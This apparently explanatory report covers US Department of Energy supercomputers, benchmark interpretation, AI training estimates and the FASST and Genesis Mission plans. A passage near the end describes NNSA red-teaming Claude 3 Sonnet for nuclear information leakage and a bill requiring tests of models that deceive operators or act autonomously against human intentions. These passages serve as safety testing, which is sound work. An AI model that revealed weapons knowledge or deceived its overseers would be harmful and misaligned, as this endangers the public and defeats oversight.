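# US Department of Energy AI computing, from the FASST proposal to the Genesis Mission

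## The national laboratories and what their supercomputers can do

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for energy policy, the country's nuclear weapons and much of its basic research in the physical sciences. It owns 17 national laboratories, which house the government's largest supercomputers. In 2024 DOE proposed an initiative called FASST to use those machines, and the scientific data associated with them, for artificial intelligence. In November 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order giving the department a broader programme, the Genesis Mission. The capabilities of the laboratories' computers partly determine what either plan can achieve, but the speeds usually reported in the news are a poor guide to those capabilities.

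DOE owns supercomputers because of the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb during the Second World War, left behind laboratories at Los Alamos, Oak Ridge and Argonne. The Atomic Energy Commission took them over in 1947, and DOE inherited them when Congress created the department in 1977. Weapons designers were among the earliest heavy users of electronic computers, because nobody can work out by hand how a nuclear explosion unfolds. Their need for computing grew after the United States stopped testing weapons underground in 1992, because the weapons laboratories have since had to assess ageing warheads by other means, mainly simulation.

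Ten of the 17 laboratories, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Argonne in Illinois, come under the Office of Science, the part of DOE that funds civilian basic research. Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore come under the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE that maintains US nuclear weapons. Other DOE offices, such as those for nuclear energy and environmental clean-up, oversee the remaining four. Which part of DOE oversees a laboratory largely determines who may use its computers.

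### Three exascale machines

A computer is exascale if it can do at least one exaflop, or 10^18 operations a second, in high-precision arithmetic. High precision here means 64-bit arithmetic, which stores each number in 64 binary digits, enough for about 16 decimal digits. Physics simulations usually need this precision because they calculate a system's changes over many small steps, and the rounding errors build up. AI training tolerates rounding errors better because it repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in only roughly the right direction. It mostly uses low-precision arithmetic, with 16 bits or fewer per number.

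Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so the same chip can process far more of them per second. For example, AMD rates its MI300A, the chip inside Livermore's El Capitan, at 61.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second in its general-purpose units and 122.6 trillion in its matrix units. At 16 bits, the rating is 980.6 trillion.

DOE has three exascale machines: Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan.

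| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge | Argonne | Lawrence Livermore |
| Part of DOE | Office of Science | Office of Science | NNSA |
| In service | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Approximate cost | $600 million | $500 million | $600 million |
| Main chips | about 38,000 AMD MI250X | about 64,000 Intel GPU Max | 46,080 AMD MI300A |
| Power draw | 24.6 MW | 38.7 MW | 29.7 MW |
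| Linpack score, 64-bit | 1.353 exaflops | 1.012 exaflops | 1.809 exaflops |
| World rank, November 2026 | 3rd | 4th | 2nd |
| Mixed-precision score | 11.4 exaflops | 11.6 exaflops | 16.7 exaflops |

The power draws and Linpack scores come from *June 2026* (2026), an edition of TOP500's twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers. They still hold because the top ten did not change in the November 2026 edition. Older descriptions of El Capitan often give 44,544 chips, which was its size when it first appeared on the list, according to Lockwood's *El Capitan*. Livermore has since added more, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *El Capitan* now lists 46,080.

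DOE's three machines held the top three places in TOP500's *November 2025* list (2025). LineShine, a Chinese computer in Shenzhen, took first place in June 2026 with a score of 2.198 exaflops. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) reports that it kept first place that November. Whether this puts DOE behind in AI depends on what the test measures.

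### What Linpack measures

TOP500 ranks computers by a single test, High Performance Linpack. The computer uses 64-bit arithmetic to solve *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, where every unknown can appear in every equation. The standard method of elimination takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the time taken.

El Capitan's first listed run took 6,306 seconds at 1.742 exaflops, according to Lockwood. That is about 1.1 × 10^22 operations, which implies a system of roughly 25 million equations. The coefficients alone would fill about five petabytes, most of the machine's memory. The test is serious because tens of thousands of chips have to work together for almost two hours without a fatal error, and the method is the same for everyone.

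HPL measures only one kind of work, and El Capitan's speed depends heavily on the kind. A companion test called HPCG is closer to many real scientific programs, which spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. El Capitan reaches 0.017 exaflops on HPCG, under one percent of its theoretical peak. A third test, HPL-MxP, lets the computer do most of the solving in low precision and then refine the answer to 64-bit accuracy. El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on that test, nearly a thousand times its HPCG result.

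Of the three results, the mixed-precision one is the closest to AI work, and it ranks the machines differently. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts El Capitan first, Aurora second and Frontier third on HPL-MxP. LineShine comes fourth with 7.92 exaflops because it has only general-purpose processors and no dedicated low-precision hardware. Among DOE's machines, Aurora gains the most from the change of test. It is the slowest of the three on Linpack but slightly faster than Frontier on HPL-MxP. Using the Linpack table to compare national AI capacity would therefore put the leading machines in the wrong order.

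A bigger problem is that owners submit results voluntarily, so "second fastest in the world" means second among the machines whose owners ran the test and sent in the score. Many large machines never appear, including those at China's national laboratories (The Next Platform, 2025). Most of the largest commercial AI sites are also missing. Microsoft's H100-based cloud system, Eagle, is in seventh place, but the top ten includes none of the five biggest AI data centres tracked by the research organisation Epoch AI.

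### How long El Capitan would take to train a large model

A rough calculation is more informative than a rank. The time to train a model is

days = total operations ÷ (low-precision peak speed × share of peak achieved × 86,400)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Take a training run of 10^26 operations, the size above which President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report to the government. El Capitan has 46,080 chips, and at AMD's rating of 980.6 trillion 16-bit operations a second each, its combined peak is about 45 exaflops.

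No training run uses all of that capacity, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models* (Dash et al., 2023) reports reaching 32 to 38 percent of Frontier's peak with models of 22 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). At 35 percent, El Capitan would do about 16 exaflops of useful work, and the run would take **about 73 days**. This estimate assumes use of the entire machine, no interruptions, and software as well tuned as in the Frontier tests.

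El Capitan's peak speed is uncertain. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's hardware page lists a half-precision (16-bit) peak of 18.2 exaflops, well under half of what AMD's chip rating implies, and the two figures do not reconcile. With the lower figure and the same 35 percent, the run would take about six months. AMD's figure seems the better one to use here, because El Capitan's 16.7 exaflops on the HPL-MxP benchmark would be 92 percent of Livermore's figure, a higher share of peak than any machine in the top ten reaches on ordinary Linpack. The same result is an unremarkable 37 percent of AMD's figure. This is an inference from a benchmark, though, and a timed training run on El Capitan would be much better evidence.

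Either way, using the Linpack score of 1.809 exaflops as the working speed in the formula would give a misleading estimate of 640 days for the job.

The largest commercial site that Epoch AI lists is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI. Epoch puts its computing capacity at the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip commonly used as a yardstick. An H100 and an MI300A have almost the same peak speed at low precision, so on this measure El Capitan is equivalent to about 46,000 H100s, or 3 percent of Colossus 2. At the same 35 percent of peak, Colossus 2 could in principle finish the 10^26-operation run in a little over two days.

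The comparison describes only what the hardware could do in principle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) draws on satellite images, permits and company statements, and says that its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. It also warns that a site need not devote itself to one training run. Colossus 2 has several users, and spreading one job over more than a million chips is harder than simple division suggests. Still, an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction is small compared with the roughly thirtyfold gap in hardware.

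The gap is also recent. When El Capitan first topped the list in November 2024, the largest AI site in Epoch AI's records was Colossus 1, with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, and El Capitan had nearly half as much low-precision capacity. Since August 2024 the capacity of the largest site has doubled about every seven months, while a DOE supercomputer stays roughly the same size after delivery.

The companies have pulled ahead mainly by building on a larger scale than DOE, and poor engineering at DOE does not seem to be the problem. Livermore gives El Capitan's peak power as 36 megawatts, and Epoch puts the computing hardware at Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts. That is about 35 times the power for about 32 times the nominal AI capacity. DOE has since turned to newer machines designed more directly for AI, including Lux, Equinox and Solstice, but the machines with a public record of measured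 performance are Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan.

### Who gets the time

Frontier and Aurora are open to scientists outside DOE and are free for users who publish their results. A yearly competition called INCITE allocates about 60 percent of the machines' time. Researchers from universities, companies and laboratories, in the United States or abroad, submit proposals, and reviewers judge the science and whether the project needs a machine of this size. A second competition favours work close to DOE's missions, and the computing centres keep some time to allocate at their discretion.

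This works well for serving many sciences at once, but less well for training one very large AI model, which would take up most of a machine for weeks or months while every other project waited. AI work on these computers has therefore tended to involve scientific models and relatively short runs.

ORBIT, a model for predicting weather and climate, is one of the larger examples. Wang and colleagues scaled it to 113 billion parameters on Frontier (*ORBIT*, 2024). Their tests used 49,152 graphics processors, which AMD packages two to a chip, or nearly two-thirds of the machine. The system sustained 0.68 to 1.6 exaflops in low-precision arithmetic, depending on the configuration.

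Those numbers are impressive for a climate model, which is usually far smaller, but they also suggest that the 73-day estimate may be optimistic. Even 1.6 exaflops is only about 17 percent of the chips' rated 16-bit peak, half the share that Dash and colleagues got with language models. If El Capitan did no better than 17 percent, the 10^26-operation run would take about 150 days. ORBIT has a different design from a language model, and its figures come from tests of speed at increasing scale, so they do not establish what a carefully tuned run could reach, though they do show that using more of a machine does not guarantee using it efficiently.

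El Capitan, by contrast, sits in Livermore's Secure Computing Facility, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems*, and its main users are weapons scientists at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia. The machine was dedicated in January 2025 and cost $600 million, according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). At the end of 2024, Livermore officials expected it to join the classified network in mid-March, as Salem reported in *Wrap up* (2024). NNSA later told the House Armed Services Committee that El Capitan was running classified simulations of nuclear weapons in full three dimensions.

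The work involves keeping existing warheads reliable as their materials age and designing replacements. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2024) names two warheads in development, the W87-1 and the W93. In both cases, scientists are trying to predict the behaviour of a device they cannot set off, so they care about 64-bit accuracy and how wrong a prediction might be.

Some of the AI models used in this work are trained on the output of simulations. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Scaling El Capitan ATPESC 2025* (2025) lists three uses for the extra computing power: better physics, higher resolution in three dimensions, and large ensembles for estimating uncertainty and training AI. An ensemble is the same simulation run many times with slightly different inputs. A model trained on the results can learn to approximate the simulation with a fraction of the computing. Producing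 this training data relies on 64-bit arithmetic, which matters little in training a chatbot. Few commercial AI sites have comparable simulation codes or reason to run them.

Livermore also has Tuolumne, an unclassified machine for open science. It uses the same parts as El Capitan but is a tenth of the size, with 4,608 chips. By the formula above, the 10^26-operation run would take Tuolumne about two years.

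On El Capitan, scheduling limits would be as much of an obstacle to such a run as the hardware. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory limits a normal job to 24 hours and to 4,150 of the machine's 11,520 nodes, each of which holds four chips. Anything larger needs a special request. The time limit is an inconvenience, since a training run can save its progress and restart each day. The size limit is more serious because it raises the estimate from 73 days to about 200, even if the run gets back-to-back daily slots. To finish in 73 days, the run would need the whole computer, and NNSA would have to suspend its weapons simulations for two and a half months.

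## What the two plans set out to do: FASST in 2024 and the Genesis order in 2025

DOE's planners faced the same shortage of machine time when they drew up FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology). Rick Stevens, who headed computing at Argonne and helped design the initiative, told a DOE advisory committee in May 2024 that building its models could "completely consume" Frontier and Aurora. DOE would need more supercomputers for other scientists to keep their access. Stevens also wanted about 2,000 more staff, according to *'AI for Science' Initiative at DOE Gains Traction* (2024), an article from the American Institute of Physics' policy news service.

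FASST had no funding of its own for any of this, and neither did the Genesis Mission when President Trump ordered it 18 months later. The official texts are good evidence of what each administration wanted but much weaker evidence of what either could deliver.

### FASST's four parts

Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced FASST on 7 May 2024 at an AI exhibition in Washington. He asked the audience to imagine a model like ChatGPT that "speaks physics and chemistry", according to Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* (2024). Helena Fu, who ran DOE's office for emerging technologies, said FASST would take on problems that companies would not or could not invest in.

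Stevens attributed this to cost, saying companies had told DOE that they were interested in scientific models but could not afford to build them. But the industry was already spending more than DOE on computing, so it seems more likely that the companies saw better uses for their money. That would still leave a gap for the government to fill.

Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm released a roadmap for FASST in July 2024. In the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she presented FASST as an extension of DOE's existing job of running supercomputers and research facilities for the country. She also argued that AI could help with climate change and cancer, provided that DOE also managed AI's growing demand for electricity.

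One of the plan's four parts was "AI-ready" data, both classified and unclassified. DOE's X-ray sources, accelerators and simulations produce huge amounts of data, usually in whatever format suited the team that collected it, and somebody has to clean, label and standardise it before a model can learn from it. The plan was vague about the standard the data had to meet, and Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, described "AI-ready" as "whatever that means".

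A second part was computing, chiefly a new generation of energy-efficient AI supercomputers. Another part was safe, secure and trustworthy models. DOE would build foundation models (large models trained on broad data that others can adapt to particular tasks) and study how such models behave. The last part was applications, such as finding battery materials or managing the electricity grid. Stevens gave 11 examples of possible models and thought each would take around 100 people to develop and evaluate. About 200,000 researchers might use the finished models each day.

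In September 2024 DOE issued its *Request for Information on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology* (2024) to ask the public how it should carry out FASST. Responses were due on 11 November, six days after the presidential election.

### What became of FASST and its bill

The Biden administration asked Congress for $455 million for DOE's AI projects in fiscal 2025. That was 53 percent more than DOE spent in fiscal 2023, so DOE spent about $300 million that year. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy consultant, told Axios that FASST would arguably need tens of billions of dollars over five years.

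Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed something closer to that scale. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), would have authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion. An authorization permits spending up to a given amount, but Congress must still appropriate the money separately. The bill also called for at least eight AI research centres at national laboratories, each receiving at least $30 million a year, and at least 500 new researchers.

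In November 2024 Manchin's committee replaced the bill's text, dropping the $2.4 billion. The new version kept the programme, the centres and the hiring target without specifying an amount for any of them. The only spending clause left was an open-ended one for screening foreign visitors to the laboratories. Summaries of the bill still often give the original figure, including *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. The bill died when that Congress ended in January 2025, and AGORA lists it as defunct.

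FASST did no better in the annual budget. Senate appropriators backed the initiative and recommended a new $100 million line for AI, according to the Computing Research Association (2024), but their bill never became law. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing act that mostly extended the previous year's funding, and Trump signed it in March 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

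FASST therefore never became a funded programme, though much of its content survived. Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Executive Order Launches AI ‘Genesis Mission’*, noted that the two plans were similar, since both set out to link the laboratories' computers and pool their data. AIP also found that some early Genesis awards came from competitions that DOE had first opened in 2024.

### What the Genesis order requires

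Trump signed Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot provide new funding or create new legal powers, and a later president can revoke it.

The order's central demand, in section 3 of the Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), is that DOE build and run an American Science and Security Platform. The platform has six parts:

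- computing for training and running models, both on DOE's supercomputers and in secure commercial clouds
- AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps, to explore designs, evaluate experiments and automate research
- predictive models, simulations and design tools
- foundation models for particular sciences
- secure access to government, company and open data, as well as synthetic data from DOE's own computers
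- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

The intended result is a closed loop in which, for example, a model proposes a new alloy, a robotic laboratory makes and tests it, and the measurements go back into the model to improve its next proposal. The Senate's FASST bill had also called for AI-run laboratories, but the Genesis order put more emphasis on agents.

Most of the order's other demands have dates attached.

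| Due | Task |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 (60 days) | DOE lists at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 30 days after DOE submits the list | The White House science adviser reviews it and coordinates an expanded version |
| 22 February 2026 (90 days) | DOE identifies available computing, storage and networks |
| 24 March 2026 (120 days) | DOE chooses the first data and models, and plans how to add outside data |
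| 22 July 2026 (240 days) | DOE reviews robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 (270 days) | DOE seeks to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 (one year) | DOE sends the president its first annual report |

The challenges must cover advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors. DOE's first public list had 26.

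Nearly all the order's deadlines are for lists, plans and reviews. The exception is the August 2026 deadline, which requires DOE only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, if the law and its budget allow. A modest demonstration on a single problem would satisfy it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025), in a legal analysis titled *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*, also describe the near-term tasks as mainly planning and coordination. That is a reasonable way to start a large programme, but it fits poorly with the order's comparison of itself to the Manhattan Project.

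The platform has to meet federal rules on classification, supply chains and cybersecurity. Outside users must also comply with privacy and export-control law, and DOE has to vet them to "the highest standards". The order leaves DOE to define those standards. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that the order also leaves open who can use the platform, and whether it will serve science broadly or mainly national security.

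The terms for companies and universities are also unfinished. DOE must write standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing, and policies on who owns and may sell the results. For example, a company's model, trained partly on government data, might design a material that a government robot then makes. The order requires DOE to have a policy on who owns the invention but does not specify what that policy should be.

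The Genesis order provides no money. Some version of the phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears seven times, and the only expense the order assigns is the cost of its own publication, which DOE must pay. Congress had separately given DOE $150 million for AI models in a budget law earlier that year, and Sokhansanj and Arnold note that the order's tasks fit that funding well.

### Doubling research productivity

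The best-known aim of the Genesis Mission, to double research productivity within a decade, comes from a press release that DOE issued the same day as the order, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025). The release gave the aim as to "double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering". The order does not mention doubling, and its stated aim is only to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment into research and development".

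A White House fact sheet from that day, *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), stated the aim more cautiously, as to "dramatically expand" the productivity and impact of federal research. By July 2026 the aim had become doubling "America's R&D output", according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That November, the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) again described the aim in terms of productivity and impact.

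These are different goals. Productivity is output divided by what goes in, such as money or researchers' time. If research spending and results both doubled, output would double but productivity would not change. Productivity could also double with no increase in output, if spending halved and results stayed the same. It also matters a great deal whether the goal covers federal research or all American research, most of which companies pay for.

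None of these statements includes a way to measure progress. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year, but the goal has no unit of output, no baseline year, and no method for separating the effect of AI from everything else that affects research.

The closest thing to a measure is the annual report to the president, which must cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies". Although these would be easy to count, the counts would be hard to interpret, particularly for publications, because AI can make papers quicker to write without improving the science.

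In its fact sheet, the White House argues for the mission on the grounds that research budgets have soared since the 1990s while new drug approvals have fallen and each result has taken more researchers. The fact sheet gives no figures, but DOE could define and track results per researcher, at least in a few fields. Unless it does, nobody will be able to tell in 2035 whether the mission met its main goal.

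### Who is in charge

The order divides leadership of the mission between the White House and DOE, where the energy secretary, Chris Wright, is responsible for carrying it out. Wright, who founded the fracking services company Liberty Energy, argues that the national laboratories' computers and data can keep the United States ahead in AI. In DOE's launch release, he compared the mission to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

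Wright put Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science and formerly IBM's head of research, in charge of running the mission day to day. In a *Science* article with the physicist Kathryn Moler, Gil argued that researchers using AI must produce results that others can verify, with data, methods and code open to public scrutiny (McKenzie 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*). Such openness will be hard to achieve on a platform that also holds classified and proprietary data. A year later Gil was still in charge, promoting an "Internet of Science" and denying reports that DOE was diverting research money to Genesis (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

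Under the order, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, provides "general leadership" and coordinates the other agencies. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and later an executive at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. McKenzie quotes him calling Genesis the "largest marshaling of the federal government's scientific apparatus since the Apollo Project".

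The White House and DOE have since described the arrangement differently. In July 2026 the White House called the mission "led by the White House", with more than 15 agencies taking part. In its anniversary fact sheet in November, DOE said that it leads the mission in coordination with Kratsios. Both descriptions have some basis in the order. In practice Kratsios can convene agencies and issue guidance, while Wright and Gil control the laboratories and the platform, so DOE probably has more influence over what gets built.

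### Security aims and the testing of AI models

The plans have a lot in common technically. They differ more in legal form and in their approach to the risks of AI itself.

| | FASST, 2024 | Genesis order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | DOE proposal, with a Senate bill that died | Executive order |
| Money | $455 million requested for DOE's AI projects; $12 billion over five years in the bill's first version | None |
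| Computing | New energy-efficient AI supercomputers | DOE's machines, secure clouds and partners' resources |
| Data | Mainly DOE's own, classified and unclassified | DOE's, plus other agencies', universities' and companies' |
| Model safety testing | Part of the plan, with a detailed programme in the bill | No clause |
| Security aims | Competing with rivals, maintaining weapons, preventing misuse of AI | Technological dominance, national security, a secure platform |

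Competition with foreign powers is a theme of both plans. Stevens warned in 2024 of "adversarial Sino-Russian players", and the Genesis order opens by describing a race for global technology dominance. Senators also worried about espionage at the laboratories. Their revised bill would have required DOE's counterintelligence office to assess visitors from certain countries. According to the bill, about 40,000 foreign citizens had received access in fiscal 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

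Both plans also involved nuclear weapons. Axios named modernising the stockpile as one of the first likely uses of FASST. When DOE launched Genesis, it promised AI systems to keep the stockpile safe and reliable, and NNSA soon sought partners to develop classified AI and "self-improving" models for physics and engineering. A challenge announced in July 2026 is meant to speed up the design, testing and certification of weapon components, both conventional and nuclear. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* contrasts this kind of work with DOE's description of Genesis as a push for scientific discovery. That contrast fits the White House fact sheet, which left weapons out of its list of priority areas, but it is less fair to DOE, which mentioned the stockpile on the first day.

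Using AI in weapons work creates security problems. Kaushik warned in 2024 that a model trained on classified data could give an adversary "a single point of attack" for extracting that data. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that partnerships with AI companies spread sensitive data across more networks, some with weaker security. The Genesis order's rules on vetting and cybersecurity address both problems in principle.

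The order does not address whether AI models could help someone else build a weapon, a question that was a large part of DOE's AI work in 2024. A company cannot easily test for this alone, because much of the knowledge needed to judge answers about nuclear weapons is classified. From April 2024, NNSA specialists therefore red-teamed Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it reveal dangerous nuclear information. They worked in a top-secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a leading AI model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

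The Senate bill would have written a much wider version into law. It would have required DOE to evaluate AI systems for their ability to assist with nuclear, chemical and biological threats, write malware, deceive their operators, and act autonomously against human intentions. Lockwood thought AI governance was the most compelling part of FASST.

By contrast, the safeguards in the Genesis order mostly protect the platform and its data. Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that important work remains, because a system combining biological data, powerful models and automated laboratories could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. Federal rules on such research were still being revised when Trump signed the order.

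In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, under which DOE had been testing models, but NNSA continued its work with Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA spent a year red-teaming and then gave the company a set of indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy or medicine. In August 2025 the two were building a tool to detect misuse.

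In early 2026, Trump told agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. DOE began reviewing all its contracts with the company, Salem reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had taken the lead in testing new models before release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation oversees a multi-agency testing group, and leading companies have agreed to submit their models, according to *US to evaluate upcoming models*. So DOE's testing role outlasted the Biden administration, but it was much smaller than the Senate bill envisaged. The Commerce tests focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons, where NNSA's knowledge is hardest to replace, are not on that list, and it is unclear who now checks new models for that risk.

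## What DOE has built and awarded since the order

Most of the new computers that DOE now links to the Genesis Mission were announced before the mission began. DOE announced Lux and Discovery, both for Oak Ridge, on 27 October 2025. NVIDIA announced Equinox and Solstice, both for Argonne, a day later. Trump signed the Genesis order four weeks after that. Since then, DOE has mainly added research awards, partnerships with companies, and work on the platform that is supposed to connect everything.

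Nearly all the public information about what DOE has built and awarded since the order comes from DOE and its suppliers. They are probably accurate about chips and contracts, which outsiders can often check, but they have been too optimistic about dates.

### The new machines

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Suppliers | Promised for | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | about 4,000 AMD MI355X | AMD, HPE, Oracle | early 2026 | running |
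| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430X | HPE, AMD | delivery in 2028, use in 2029 | on order |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA, Oracle | first half of 2026 | apparently not yet in service |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell | NVIDIA, Oracle | no date at launch | planned |
| Doudna | Berkeley | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Dell | 2026 | unclear |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | HPE | late 2027 for Mission | planned |

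Department of Energy (2025) promised to build Lux "at record speeds", and Oak Ridge National Laboratory expected it in early 2026. In July 2026 AMD still described it as under construction, with research projects due to start using it in October. Roach (2026) reported in *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* that Lux entered the list at number 14 in mid-November. Amir (2026) reported in *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* on 20 November that it was live. Lux arrived well over half a year late, but 13 months from announcement to operation is still fast for a government supercomputer.

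Lux is small compared with DOE's older machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory rates it at 20 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic. AI chips usually run half as fast at 16 bits, so Lux would reach about 10 exaflops, compared with about 45 for El Capitan. At 35 percent of that peak, the 10^26-operation training run would occupy all of Lux for about 11 months. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could cut that time by up to half. Lux looks better suited to training smaller scientific models and to running finished ones, which benefit from the 288 gigabytes of memory on each chip.

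The Argonne machines are bigger. A Blackwell chip is a little over twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so Equinox would have about half of El Capitan's AI capacity and Solstice about five times El Capitan's. Even Solstice would have only around 15 percent of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2.

NVIDIA (2025) expected Equinox in the first half of 2026, while the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* gave the date only as 2026. Neither NVIDIA nor DOE seems to have announced that Equinox is in service, so it has probably missed NVIDIA's date and has a few weeks left to meet DOE's. Oracle agreed to give DOE access to other NVIDIA chips in the meantime. Solstice had no delivery date when the companies announced it, according to ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice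 and Equinox*.

Discovery, the successor to Frontier, is a more traditional project. AMD promises full 64-bit precision on its MI430X chips, so the machine should serve physics simulation as well as AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) expects delivery in 2028 and "significantly greater performance than Frontier". Cherney (2025), in *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership*, reported for Reuters that the laboratory's director, Stephen Streiffer, expected enormous gains but could not put a number on them.

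Doudna will serve the thousands of scientists who use the Office of Science's computing centre at Berkeley. The Department of Energy's *NNSA, LANL Codesign Next-Gen Supercomputers with Tech Partners* (2026) describes two NNSA supercomputers, Mission for classified weapons work and Vision for open research.

### Who pays for Lux, and who gets to use it

DOE normally buys a supercomputer through a competition and then controls all of its computing time. Discovery follows that pattern. Lux is DOE's first attempt at an arrangement in which a company helps pay for the machine and gets a share of its computing time.

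A DOE official told Cherney that DOE hosts the computers, the companies provide the machines and the capital, and both sides share the computing power. But Oak Ridge later described AMD as "co-investing with DOE", which implies that DOE is also paying for part of the machine. The two Oak Ridge computers together make up a $1 billion deal, but it is unclear how much of that is for Lux or how AMD and DOE divide it. Oak Ridge operates Lux on DOE's behalf, but it is also unclear who owns it.

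Lux provides 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node-hour is one hour on a node of eight AI chips. Half go to the Genesis Mission, equivalent to running about 200 of the machine's 500 or so nodes all year. The other half go to paying users at DOE's standard rate. AMD will use some of this paid time to develop and test its own products, and will offer some to other companies and public bodies. The smallest purchase is 175,000 node-hours over six months, enough to run about 40 nodes continuously. Buyers can keep their work proprietary, whereas free users of Frontier have to publish.

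Whether this is a good deal for the public depends mostly on how DOE and AMD split the cost, which is undisclosed. If AMD paid for more than half of Lux, DOE got its half of the computing at a discount, and sooner than a normal purchase would have allowed. If AMD paid much less, DOE has subsidised a test site for one of its main suppliers. In either case, the paying users contribute to running costs.

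The official told Cherney that DOE wanted many more partnerships of this type. They would add capacity without waiting for Congress to fund whole machines, but each would also give a company a say in how a national laboratory uses its computing time. Lux cannot help much with nuclear weapons work because it has the same security controls as Frontier, which allow export-controlled but not classified work.

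### The American Science Cloud and the consortium

The American Science Cloud is DOE's planned service for connecting models, curated data and computing across its laboratories. A researcher should be able to find a dataset from one laboratory, train a model on another's computer and share the result without negotiating access to each separately. The service is a main part of the American Science and Security Platform, which the Genesis order requires and DOE now also calls the Genesis Mission Platform.

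It is hard to tell how much of the platform exists. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* calls it "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built". The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, still described the American Science Cloud as "to-be-built" in mid-2026, after DOE had awarded $320 million to develop the platform. AMD says Lux will support it. DOE has also promised its award winners access to AI agents, models and computing through the platform. These accounts are compatible if DOE has working parts and is still joining them together, which seems most likely.

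In May 2026 DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium to bring in companies and universities. Members are supposed to contribute computing, AI usage credits, expertise or other help in return for access to DOE's data, staff and facilities. IFP counted at least 24 organisations that had signed memorandums of understanding with DOE, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. Such memorandums usually state an intention to cooperate without committing anyone to spend a particular sum.

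Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, gives the consortium a much larger membership of more than 340, including 157 companies, 142 universities and 16 national laboratories. DOE had published the same numbers the day before for a different group, the 342 institutions taking part in its first research awards. The larger figure therefore probably describes that group, and the consortium's true size is uncertain.

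The companies' contributions are partly in kind. According to Burt, Microsoft committed $60 million, of which $40 million is cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years and $20 million is for engineering and support. A headline on the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) puts all partners' commitments at more than $800 million. If the other partners' commitments are similar, much of that total is services valued at prices the companies set themselves. The $40 million in credits probably costs Microsoft much less than that to provide, though researchers can still make good use of them.

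### From 5,000 proposals to 297 projects

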